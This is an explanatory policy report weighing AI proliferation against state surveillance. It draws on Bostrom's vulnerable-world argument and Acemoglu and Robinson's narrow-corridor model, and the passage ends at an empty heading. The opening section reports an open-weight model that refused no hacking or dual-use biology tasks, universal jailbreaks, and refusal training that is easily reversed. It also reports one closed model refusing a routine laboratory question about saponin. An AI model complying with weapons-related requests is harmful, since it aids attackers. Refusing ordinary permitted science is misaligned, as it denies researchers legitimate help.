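# Whether AI safety regimes can avoid both uncontrolled spread and a surveillance state

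## The two dangers and the question between them

An AI safety regime is a set of rules, and the people who enforce them, meant to keep dangerous AI away from those who would do harm with it. If the regime is too weak, the result is uncontrolled spread, in which dangerous capabilities reach anyone who wants them and no authority can prevent or trace their use. If it is too strong, the result can be a surveillance state, in which the officials who watch for misuse, grant permissions and sometimes forbid use turn those powers on critics, rivals or the public. The question is whether a free society can avoid both. Governments faced versions of it before AI, over nuclear material, wiretaps and bank accounts.

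Both dangers became visible in June 2026. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an AI model that anyone may download. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged it probably the most capable downloadable model then available, about level overall with the model OpenAI had released six months earlier. The nonprofit SaferAI gave it tasks in offensive hacking and in "dual-use" biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic does not let anyone download, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

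A model that refuses nothing is still not a complete guide to building a weapon. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy essay on this risk from The Counterfactual, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions about laboratory procedure, but concedes that such scores have not yet translated cleanly into guidance for building a weapon from start to finish. This is only limited reassurance, because o3 is now an old model.

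In the same month, the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). People alarmed by GLM-5.2 may wish that somebody had held the same power over Z.ai, but those who distrust the government in power will ask what would stop it from removing a model for a worse reason.

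Control also hinders legitimate everyday work. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked six models how laboratories use saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to burst human cells in a patient's sample so that the microbes stand out. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The downloadable models all answered, and a molecular biologist gave two of them 85 per cent, ten points more than the older Claude model that did reply. One question and one grader cannot show how often this happens, but security staff have met the same problem. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help.

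### Models, weights and compute

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on releasing weights safely, defines them as the parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Developers find the weights by training the model, not by writing them by hand. During training, a computer works through enormous amounts of text and other data and keeps adjusting the weights so that its next prediction is slightly better.

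Training an AI model takes compute, the work done by specialised chips, which engineers count in arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP). So far, models have improved fairly predictably with more compute. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites an estimate that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times the scale of models at the time the estimate was made. Few organisations could pay for such a run, which makes chips an attractive point of control. But the paper also reports that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a job that takes 1,000 chips today will take 125 in two years. A rule that catches the newest models by their compute can therefore miss a model that reproduces last year's abilities with fewer chips.

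Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), expects that the machines used to train a very powerful model could later run millions of copies of it. So a person who obtains the weights gets most of what the developer paid for.

AI models fall into two kinds, depending on whether outsiders can obtain them. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and every request passes through the developer's systems. The company can therefore log and screen requests, ban users and repair faults. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, for instance, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that an early version with some outer safeguards switched off rarely refused one category of dangerous request. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing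 Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request. Users can still get around the safeguards on closed models, though developers can patch the models afterwards. The Next Web notes that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", phrasings that defeat the safeguards, in models from xAI and Google.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and alter a copy. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, points out that monitoring, screening and banning all depend on control over access, which the developer gives up by publishing. A developer can still train the model to refuse, but people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models. The most cautious refused almost all dangerous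 biology requests, the least cautious refused under 10 per cent, and no open-weight model came close to the highest refusal rate. Release is also irreversible. Thinking Machines, an American developer, acknowledges this even in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which defends safe open models as public goods.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known general form of the dilemma in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom credits to luck, because people cannot un-invent things.

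He illustrates this with the atomic bomb. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and only nine states have the weapon. He asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. A ban on physics research would have failed, because the secret would have leaked or foreign scientists would have rediscovered it. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, many cities burn, the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, and police enforce the ban with informants, raids on homes and executions on the spot.

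He claims that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present state of the world, which he says has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make even the most condemned crimes virtually impossible. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

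Much of the argument depends on the size of that group. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. At present they lack the means to act. Punishment does not deter them, and Bostrom estimates that reforming half of them would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one willing user or a million, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over powers of ten. Halving the group reduces its size by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 5 to 10 per cent of a range of three to six powers.

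Bostrom lists four vulnerabilities, one of which is easy destruction by individuals. In the others, powerful states gain a strong incentive to strike, many people each do slight damage that adds up to ruin, or a technology has a hidden flaw that kills by accident. The distinction matters for AI because watching private citizens does little about a reckless race between developers. Bostrom gives a race towards superintelligent machines as a possible real example of a vulnerability caused by bad incentives.

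He then argues that giving up particular lines of research, keeping secrets and restricting materials each help in some cases but not in general, which leaves preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would have to stop any individual or small group, with extremely high reliability, from committing a gravely illegal act. Global governance would have to make states cooperate even where they have strong reasons to defect. A biological weapon that one person could release would require both, because a single state that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy, would endanger all the others.

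Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply written for the same journal, Milan Ćirković suggests mapping possible technologies in advance to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He also argues that totalitarian rule produces would-be destroyers. If so, heavy policing could enlarge the group it targets. This is little more than a hypothesis, since his main example is a character in a novel, but it is still awkward for Bostrom, who concedes in a note that his remedies might in theory increase the total danger.

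### The panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. The software sends suspicious feeds to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people watch the officers for abuse.

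He estimated that if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year, continuously monitoring the whole world population would cost roughly a trillion dollars a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He expected cheaper cameras, storage and computing to make that affordable before long. Software able to interpret all the footage seemed the most speculative component in 2019, but it seems much less so now.

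Bostrom presents all this as a thought experiment and calls the details illustrative. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have. He warns that despots could use it to shield themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could use it to hunt out unpopular beliefs, and people who know that everything is recorded might stop saying anything unusual. Even a system that a government built and left idle would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism". He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. In an interview with UnHerd, he counted a sufficiently bad global surveillance dystopia that nobody could ever overthrow as an existential risk, alongside extinction.

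Some critics treat Bostrom's panopticon as a plan. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and concentrated power, says Bostrom "proposes" it. In the discussion beneath another critique, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its writer accepted that Bostrom offers one consideration among several and read the panopticon as mostly a rhetorical device. The writer still denied that even a very deadly biotechnology would make mass surveillance necessary.

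Bostrom argues, however, that a surveillance system takes years to build and a vulnerability might open within days, so a society that waits for proof may wait too long. He concludes that fundamental changes in policing or global governance may be the only way to gain a general ability to withstand black balls. But a society that wants protection only against a few dangers it can already name, such as engineered pathogens, needs far less drastic changes, and Bostrom recommends starting with these narrower measures.

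### Three scales of watching

"Surveillance" can refer to very different arrangements. In the narrowest, a government monitors the few dozen firms that make advanced chips, own large data centres or train the most capable models. Its rules might apply only above a set amount of compute. It collects business records on who owns the chips, where they are and what large jobs they run, and these records contain little information about ordinary citizens.

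A wider scheme checks every buyer of a product. Know-your-customer rules already require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious ones to the state. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, proposes something similar for AI tools that help design biological material, with checks on who the user is and tiers of access based on risk. Bostrom suggests restricting equipment in a similar way, so that a few closely monitored providers make synthetic DNA to order and the public cannot freely buy the machines. Such schemes put thousands of innocent people on a register, and private companies do much of the monitoring.

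The freedom tags represent surveillance at its widest scale, with the state watching everyone all the time. Bostrom mentions a reduced version in which only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear them.

A free society might comfortably tolerate the monitoring of forty chip owners but not survive the tags. The answer may differ at each scale, and evidence about one scale does not apply to another without further argument.

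The scales of surveillance are still connected. While a model sits on a company's servers, watching the company may be enough. Once the weights are on home computers, no company sees the requests, so the state can either check the buyers of whatever a weapon-maker needs next or try to look inside the homes. Uncontrolled spread can therefore lead to a surveillance state. The Intelligence Curse makes a similar political argument, that the threat of havoc gives governments a reason to centralise power. It proposes hardening the world instead, by screening DNA orders, monitoring wastewater for pathogens and making software more secure. These measures include know-your-customer rules for dangerous biological materials, so the paper accepts monitoring buyers, the middle scale of surveillance, even though it opposes a panopticon.

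Others would tolerate the spread. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open models able to help amateurs make bioweapons would cause perhaps 100,000 expected deaths a year. It still judges the benefits larger, because open models reduce later and greater risks such as losing control of AI. The figure is one person's guess, offered with a lot of uncertainty, but it gives an idea of how many deaths some people would accept to avoid restriction.

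### A question that evidence can settle

Bullock and colleagues warn that AI could strengthen the state's surveillance until nothing restrains the state, or strengthen private actors until the state can no longer govern. They place liberty in a narrow corridor between these two outcomes, an idea they take from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. This framing is more useful than asking whether safety and liberty conflict in general, which is too vague to settle. With it, evidence can be used to assess a particular control, such as a register of chips or a licence to release a model, by asking three questions.

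Anyone can assess whether a control needs wide monitoring by listing what information it collects and from how many people, then asking whether less would do. Amodei similarly urges governments to impose the least burden that gets the job done, and to keep rules limited until evidence supports stronger ones.

A court, legislature or newspaper can check a monitoring agency only if it can find out what the agency does and has some way to make it stop. Bostrom sketches a technical aid, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the monitoring system operates and officials see only the information they legitimately need. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

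Governments have held similar powers before, and the records of nuclear licensing, secret wiretapping and bank reporting show what officials collected, how they misused it and who corrected them. With encryption, by contrast, American agencies tried to block strong codes in the 1970s and 1980s and failed. None of these precedents fits AI exactly. Uranium is scarce, while a file of model weights costs almost nothing to copy, so a regime that controlled uranium may not control AI.

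## Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of strong but constrained states

Whether a new monitoring power endangers a free society depends partly on how well the public can already resist its government. Acemoglu and Robinson built a theory on that idea in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) and later published a mathematical version. The theory matters for AI safety because letting officials track chips or forbid a model makes the state stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a stronger state does not always threaten liberty and that a weak one does not protect it.

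### The corridor and the Red Queen

According to *The permanent struggle for liberty*, an MIT News article about their book, Acemoglu and Robinson take their idea of liberty from John Locke. On this view, people must be able to live without violence, intimidation and "other demeaning acts", and to make choices without fear of unreasonable punishment. People can lack this liberty even without a government, because stateless communities often prevent bloodshed through customs so restrictive that Acemoglu and Robinson call them a "cage of norms". A state can free people from these customs by protecting them from their neighbours, but its rulers can then use the same strength to repress everyone.

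Acemoglu and Robinson call the state Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for it. An absent Leviathan is a weak state, which leaves people at the mercy of clans and patriarchs. A despotic Leviathan dominates its society. A shackled Leviathan is strong enough to enforce the law but constrained by an organised public.

The corridor can be drawn on a graph with the power of society on the horizontal axis and the power of the state on the vertical axis. Constrained states lie in a band that rises diagonally, where the two powers are roughly equal. Above the band, the state is too strong for society to constrain, and below it, society is too strong for anyone to govern.

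A country stays in the corridor only if its state and society both keep growing stronger. Officials acquire new powers, citizens organise to watch them, and the public then demands more of the state, which must become more capable to meet those demands. Acemoglu and Robinson name this race after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must keep running just to stay in the same place. One of their examples comes from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who studied protest in Britain between 1758 and 1833. As the government's revenue, spending and staff grew, people who had once protested about local matters formed national associations and clubs.

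Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, a review of the book, describes two ways the race can go wrong. The state may gain power faster than the public learns to hold it to account, and slide towards despotism. Or a suspicious public may deny the state money and authority, so that it performs badly, which seems to justify the suspicion. Critics of AI regulation usually worry about despotism. But an AI agency with too few staff to find violations would be an example of the second failure, and its poor performance would make voters less willing to fund it.

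### The formal model

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) model this story as a game between the "elite", who control the state, and "society", meaning everyone else. State capacity, *s*, is the elite's ability to tax, administer and enforce decisions across the territory. Society's capacity, *x*, is its ability to organise and act together. Both range from 0 to 1.

From time to time the two sides clash, and the winner takes all the country's income. The elite wins if

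s ≥ x + σ

where σ is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, that stands for luck. Greater capacity therefore improves a side's chances without guaranteeing victory. If H is the probability distribution of σ, the elite wins with probability H(s − x).

Each side decides how much to invest in its own capacity by comparing the benefit with the cost. The benefit of a little more capacity is the increase in its chance of winning, h(s − x), which is the height of the bell-like curve of σ at the current gap. The curve peaks at zero, so extra capacity is worth most when the sides are evenly matched and little when one is far ahead, because a side that is almost sure to win or lose gains little by trying harder.

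Investing in capacity has an ordinary cost, c, which rises with the amount a side invests. A side whose capacity is below a threshold, γ, also pays a surcharge on each unit of investment, which grows with its distance below the threshold. Acemoglu and Robinson justify the surcharge with the example of the British excise, a tax on goods. The government had to train, pay, supervise and station officers across the country before the system worked, but could then expand it cheaply. Political movements face similar starting costs. Capacity also decays at a steady rate, δ, so a side that stops investing loses what it has.

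Putting these together gives equation 7 of the paper, the pair of differential equations that drive the model:

dx/dt = max{ (cₓ′)⁻¹[ h(x − s) − max(γₓ − x, 0) ], 0 } − δ

ds/dt = max{ (cₛ′)⁻¹[ h(s − x) − max(γₛ − s, 0) ], 0 } − δ

The expression in square brackets is the benefit of extra capacity minus any surcharge. The function (c′)⁻¹ converts it into the amount of investment at which the cost of the next unit equals its benefit. Investment cannot fall below zero. Subtracting decay from investment gives the rate of growth.

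Under the paper's assumptions, these equations have exactly three stable outcomes. In the first, both sides reach full capacity, x = s = 1. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the inclusive state, and it is a constrained state in this report's terms. The second is despotism, in which society's capacity falls to zero and the state keeps an intermediate amount. The third is a weak state, in which the state's capacity falls to zero and society keeps an intermediate amount. A country's starting point determines which outcome it reaches.

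The basic model holds national income constant whatever the two sides do, so its three outcomes come entirely from the contest between them and not from constrained states being richer.

### A worked example

Simple numbers show how this works. Let h(z) = 1 − |z|, let the marginal cost of investing an amount i be 0.3 + i, and let δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.4 for both sides. This simplifies the paper's assumptions in two places. Acemoglu and Robinson require a smooth h, whereas this one has a corner at zero, and they require the two sides to face different marginal costs when they merely replace what decays. The remaining conditions hold. Society's equation then becomes

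dx/dt = max{ 0.7 − |x − s| − max(0.4 − x, 0), 0 } − 0.1

and the state's is the same with x and s exchanged.

Suppose society starts at 0.3 and the state at 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so extra capacity is worth 0.8 to each side. Society is 0.1 below the threshold, which reduces its benefit to 0.7. It invests until the marginal cost reaches 0.7, at i = 0.4, and after decay it grows at a rate of 0.3. The state is above the threshold, so its benefit stays at 0.8 and it grows at 0.4. Society soon passes the threshold, and both keep growing until they reach (1, 1).

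Now suppose that something such as a war, or emergency powers taken in a crisis, raises the state's initial capacity by 0.4. The gap becomes 0.6, so extra capacity is worth only 0.4. The surcharge reduces that to 0.3 for society, which equals the cost of the first unit, so society invests nothing and begins to decay. The table shows both cases, along with the same 0.4 rise in a country that starts with a strong society and almost no state.

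| Start (x, s) | Society's growth rate at the start | State's growth rate at the start | End (x, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.5) | +0.3 | +0.4 | (1, 1), constrained |
| (0.3, 0.9), after a rise of 0.4 in s | −0.1 | 0 | (0, 0.6), despotic |
| (0.6, 0.1) | +0.1 | −0.1 | (0.6, 0), weak |
| (0.6, 0.5), after a rise of 0.4 in s | +0.5 | +0.5 | (1, 1), constrained |

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the same push toward a stronger state can ruin one society and rescue another, a result they call conditional comparative statics. This is the most useful part of their theory for anyone considering giving the state a new power, because it means there is no general answer to whether more state capacity endangers liberty.

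The despotic state also ends up weaker than the constrained one, with a capacity of 0.6 instead of 1. Once society has collapsed, the elite wins 92 per cent of contests and has little reason to invest further. At (1, 1) it wins only half and must keep investing. This runs against the common belief that a government must choose between being effective and accountable.

The example also has a tipping point. Starting from (0.3, 0.5), society survives a rise in state capacity of up to about 0.24 but collapses after a larger one. After a rise of 0.25, society's capacity keeps growing at first, from 0.30 to about 0.32, and then falls, so someone watching only the early figures would conclude that the new power had done no harm.

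Once society's capacity is above 0.4, however, no increase in the state's capacity can reverse its growth, because *s* cannot exceed 1. In this example, a well-organised society can fall to despotism only if its own capacity is damaged, as it would if something cut that capacity from 1 to 0.3 while the state's stayed at 1. This makes surveillance worrying, because it can make people afraid to organise as well as increase what officials are able to do. A register of data centres adds to *s* and takes almost nothing from *x*, whereas Bostrom's freedom tags would greatly increase *s* and greatly reduce *x*.

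The traps depend on the players being short-sighted. In the basic model, each generation cares only about the present. Acemoglu and Robinson also analyse players who plan ahead, and find the same three outcomes if those players discount the future heavily enough. If both sides are sufficiently patient, (1, 1) becomes the only stable outcome, wherever they start, because even a society that is far behind would keep investing in capacity it could use later. Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is the more realistic assumption, since ruling families die out, lose wars or lose their states. But the paper does not measure how far ahead people look, so its conclusion about how hard despotism is to escape depends on an untested assumption.

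### Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes by comparing Switzerland with Prussia and with Montenegro. Switzerland and Prussia shared institutions that came from the Germanic tribes, the Carolingian kings and feudalism. Switzerland and Montenegro were both mountainous and had clans and herding economies. They argue that the outcomes differed because the states were not equally strong at the start.

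Acemoglu and Robinson see the Swiss state as the product of a long conflict between organised communities and local lords. In 1291 men from three cantons swore an oath to defend one another and settle their disputes. Their charter rejected any judge who had bought his office or came from outside the valleys, which undercut their Habsburg rulers. Men took part directly in the cantons' assemblies, and the cantons made further pacts and defeated Habsburg armies at Morgarten in 1315 and Sempach in 1386. Delegates from all the cantons met regularly after 1415.

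Frederick William, who came to power in Brandenburg-Prussia in 1640, wanted an army and had to negotiate the taxes to pay for it with representative assemblies called Estates. In 1653 one of these granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and, more importantly, let his own officials collect the money, in exchange for a tax exemption for the nobility. Once he had his own bureaucracy, he began to tax without consent, took away the Estates' militias, and had leading opponents intimidated or arrested. By 1659 the Estates had retreated to local affairs.

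In Montenegro, clans resisted every attempt to create a state. The ruling bishop could not force anyone to do anything. When Bishop Njegoš tried to establish a government in the 1840s, two clans revolted because it would end their independence. After his nephew Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, three clans declared themselves a separate state, and a member of one of them assassinated him in 1860.

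War affected the three places differently, as one would expect from the model. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the Habsburg threat moved the Swiss cantons into the corridor by pushing them to unite, while the Thirty Years War pushed Prussia out of it. The Montenegrin clans fought the Ottomans continually and cooperated more as a result, but not enough to form a state. These cases qualify Tilly's claim that war made the state.

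The comparison is also a test of the surprising prediction that constrained states become stronger than despotic ones. Acemoglu and Robinson measure strength by taxes as a share of national income, which they put at 5 per cent in Prussia and about 10 per cent in Switzerland in 1860. The Prussian figure comes from an estimate by the economic historian Mark Spoerer.

The Swiss figure is very rough. Central government revenue was only about 1.8 per cent of national income between 1860 and 1880. The cantons collected most taxes, but Acemoglu and Robinson found no historical estimate of how much. They note that local income taxes raised more than eleven times as much as federal ones in 1965, and that there was no federal income tax in 1860. From this they infer total revenue of about 10 per cent of national income, but they give no calculation connecting the two dates. Cantons and towns would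 have had to collect 3.2 per cent of national income just for Switzerland to match Prussia. That seems plausible, but a ratio from a century later is not enough to establish it.

Acemoglu and Robinson have some other evidence for the ranking. Feudal lords controlled Prussia's local courts, whereas Swiss communes elected their magistrates, so the Swiss state was arguably better at settling disputes. Prussia would look much stronger by military measures, since its recruitment rolls included at least a quarter of the male population after 1733. Acemoglu and Robinson also chose the three cases because their outcomes differed, and other differences between the cases could explain the results. The histories show how the mechanism could work, but they are weak evidence that it is the usual one.

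### Tests on many countries

Murphy and O'Reilly (2023), in *The Expansive Corridor*, tested the theory on a large historical dataset. They measured the state's power with an index from their earlier paper, *An Index Measuring State Capacity, 1789–2018* (O'Reilly and Murphy, 2022), which draws on Varieties of Democracy, a database that rates countries' political institutions. The index combines four ratings: the rule of law, the state's authority over its territory, the impartiality of its administration, and how far its spending goes on public goods rather than favoured groups. It uses principal component analysis to produce the single score that best captures how these ratings vary together. Murphy and O'Reilly measured society's power with the database's rating of participation in civil society.

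They first plotted each country's path over time, then tested whether a better balance between state and society predicted improvements in both, as it should if the Red Queen race works. They found "very little evidence" for the theory.

This is a serious result, but its measure of state capacity has a problem. Officials in a despotic state can tax, conscript and spy very effectively while ignoring the law, yet the state would score lower on the index because they ignore it. The index therefore partly measures constraint as well as strength. A test of whether balance makes states strong needs to measure the two separately.

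Hanioğlu and Yücel (2023), in *Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor*, used the same measures to follow 48 countries from 1855 to 2015 at ten-year intervals. They drew a corridor on the graph and divided the space into five areas. Two are outside the corridor, one where the state is too strong and one where society is. The other three are inside it, including one where both scores are below average. In the remaining two, at least one score is above average, and the state is slightly ahead in one and society in the other.

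Most countries improved on both scores wherever they started. Japan, which spent the whole period in the area of overly strong states, moved towards the corridor as its civil society grew. Countries that were low in the corridor reached its upper part in only about 10 per cent of the following decades and left the corridor in about 25 per cent. Hanioğlu and Yücel conclude that a developing country has better prospects outside the corridor. Their table supports this only for countries with an overly strong state, which reached the upper corridor in about 16 per cent of decades. Countries with an overly strong society did so in about 9 per cent, no better than those low in the corridor.

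The results for low-scoring countries still count against the basic model, in which a weak state and a similarly weak society should both grow stronger. Acemoglu and Robinson's alternative version, in which the constrained outcome is possible only once both sides pass certain thresholds, fits these countries better. The results also fit poorly with the model's claim that despotism entrenches itself, since countries with overly strong states entered the corridor in about a quarter of decades.

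Another part of the table fits the theory better. Among countries in the upper corridor, none where the state was slightly ahead of society left the corridor within the following decade, and about 10 per cent of those where society was slightly ahead did. This suggests that constrained states are fairly durable once established. But Hanioğlu and Yücel drew the boundaries themselves and ran no formal tests, and small errors in the ratings could move a country across a boundary.

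The data are compatible with the claim that where state and society are both already strong, they usually stay that way, but they do not show that a balance of power causes the two to grow stronger. The first claim is the one that matters for a democracy with an established press, courts and parties when it considers regulating AI.

### McCloskey's objection

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey objects to the theory itself. In an abstract of her long review, *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, she praises their scholarship but condemns them for welcoming an ever bigger state as long as it is caged. She thinks they treat liberty as something a benevolent Leviathan provides to children. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that people have cited the book to support calls for more state capacity, which is the use McCloskey fears.

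McCloskey (2021) also argues, in *Institutions Matter, But Not as Much as Neo-institutionalists Believe*, that Acemoglu and Robinson neglect ideas. She compares good institutions to oxygen, which people die without but which does not explain why anyone is alive. In her view, bad institutions can explain why countries stay poor, but good ones cannot explain the rise of about 3,000 per cent in real income per person since 1800. She attributes that rise to the liberal idea that ordinary people may try things without permission.

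McCloskey's most relevant point for surveillance, in *Austrians Should Reject North and Acemoglu* (2021), draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek wrote in 1956 that extensive government control produces "an alteration in the character of the people" over a generation or two, and that a strong tradition of liberty offers no protection if new institutions slowly destroy the spirit behind it. Acemoglu and Robinson quote this passage near the end of their book and answer that society can offset the danger. McCloskey finds the answer glib, because the state will already have changed the people who would have to resist it. She argues that rules are worthless without the right ethics, citing the Soviet constitution of 1936, which guaranteed free speech and private correspondence.

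Acemoglu and Robinson can accept the Soviet example. Acemoglu told MIT News that liberty comes from people who mobilise and defend it, not from "clever institutional design", which is close to what McCloskey says about constitutions. Their model also makes some room for ideas, since their account of society's capacity includes moral commitments and shared anger at injustice, which the political scientist Elisabeth Wood found at work among insurgents in El Salvador's civil war. What caused modern wealth is a separate question from what keeps a state in check.

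Her charge of statism is harder to dismiss. In the model's constrained outcome, the state is as strong as it can be, and the elite still wins half of all contests. This will do little to reassure anyone who thinks a powerful state is dangerous no matter who controls it.

The model lets the two sides' capacities decay at different rates, so the worked example can include Hayek's point. Suppose life under an intrusive state makes people lose the habit of organising, so that society's capacity decays at 0.3 instead of 0.1. From (0.3, 0.5), which previously led to the constrained outcome, society's capacity now grows briefly but collapses before reaching the threshold. The state's capacity settles at 0.6 without any sudden seizure of power. Society can offset this erosion only if it invests enough, and whether it does is a factual question. McCloskey offers suggestive cases, including how slavery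 shaped white society on the Kentucky bank of the Ohio River, but does not measure how quickly monitoring weakens the people who live under it.

Liberal Currents makes a different objection, that the theory treats society as a single player. In Weimar Germany, and in Chile under Allende, groups within society fought over control of the state. People who fear a rival faction more than the government may welcome a monitoring power as long as their side holds it. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss such divisions in their book, and describe how Sweden's Social Democrats built a coalition of farmers, unions and business, but their equations represent society with a single variable, *x*. This matters for AI because a politically divided country can have many active organisations and still be unable to unite against an agency that misuses its powers.

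### Advanced AI and the corridor

Bullock and colleagues apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of intellectual tasks. They start from the claim that technology can shift the balance between state and society, which has some historical support. They cite Sam van Noort, who argued that manufacturing employment favours democracy because it makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. They also mention writers who attribute the Arab Spring and the rise of populism to social media. If van Noort is right, AI that replaced large numbers of workers would weaken the public's power over the state, because strikes would do less harm to the government and employers.

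Bullock and colleagues' argument about AI has three main parts. The first concerns legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's word for how easily a state can see and record what its people do, through birth registers and financial reports, for example. They reason that AI able to analyse huge streams of data would let governments track individuals in far more detail. But private people could also use AI to create complicated financial structures or false identities, and billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any official could follow.

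The evidence comes from payments, not AI. Moving from cash to electronic payment made economic activity easier to track and helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave criminals a new way to launder money. This supports the idea that digital technology can help both sides, but it does not show which side AI will help more.

Today police usually look at camera footage after somebody reports a crime, but AI could watch every feed all the time. Bullock and colleagues expect that as monitoring gets cheaper, officials will enforce existing rules more strictly and monitor more areas of life. Many laws work tolerably only because officers overlook minor breaches. The paper's example is a 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. This is illegal, but human drivers regularly do it. Regulators could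 see the behaviour in the software and demanded a standard that would seem draconian if applied to people.

The Tesla case is evidence that automation can remove discretion, but it covers only one rule and one company. The further claim that strict enforcement leads to a society that can no longer resist its government is supported by argument rather than evidence. Bullock and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since perfect enforcement would expose bad laws and give legislators a reason to repeal them.

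The last part concerns bureaucracy. Governments have moved from officials who deal with people face to face, to officials who process cases on a screen, to "system-level" bureaucracies in which software makes routine decisions and few officials have any discretion. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to extend this to work that now needs human judgement. A few people could then direct an entire administration, unless somebody deliberately built in other sources of control. Human officials have loyalties and can take personal responsibility for what they do. It is unclear whether AI agents would have similar commitments, and nobody can punish an AI the way they can punish an official who breaks the law.

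This is mostly reasoning about systems that did not exist when they wrote, but it starts from a documented trend. They also give an example involving simple automation that already exists. Software at the American tax authority automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. The complicated returns of the rich are harder to automate. As a result, poor claimants are audited at a high rate, and Black single mothers are disproportionately affected. This could happen without anyone intending it, because officials enforced the law most against the people whose returns were easiest to check automatically. Any automated monitor carries a similar risk.

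In another of their cases, by contrast, better information did not by itself make the state more capable. In a field trial, software for detecting tax fraud identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that those firms did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up the warnings. A government that registered every advanced AI chip could have the same problem. It would then hold a sensitive database without being much better at stopping misuse.

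## How constraints on governments fail and hold: evidence across countries

Hanioğlu and Yücel's figures suggested that countries with a strong state and a strong society usually keep both, but the figures stop in 2015 and do not explain how a democracy loses that balance. Political scientists have studied that directly, and economists have followed governments that bought surveillance technology. The main difficulty in all this work is telling cause from effect. Surveillance might make a government despotic, or a government already becoming despotic might buy surveillance technology. The two would be correlated either way, but a healthy democracy has much more to fear from a monitoring power if surveillance causes despotism.

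### Emergency powers

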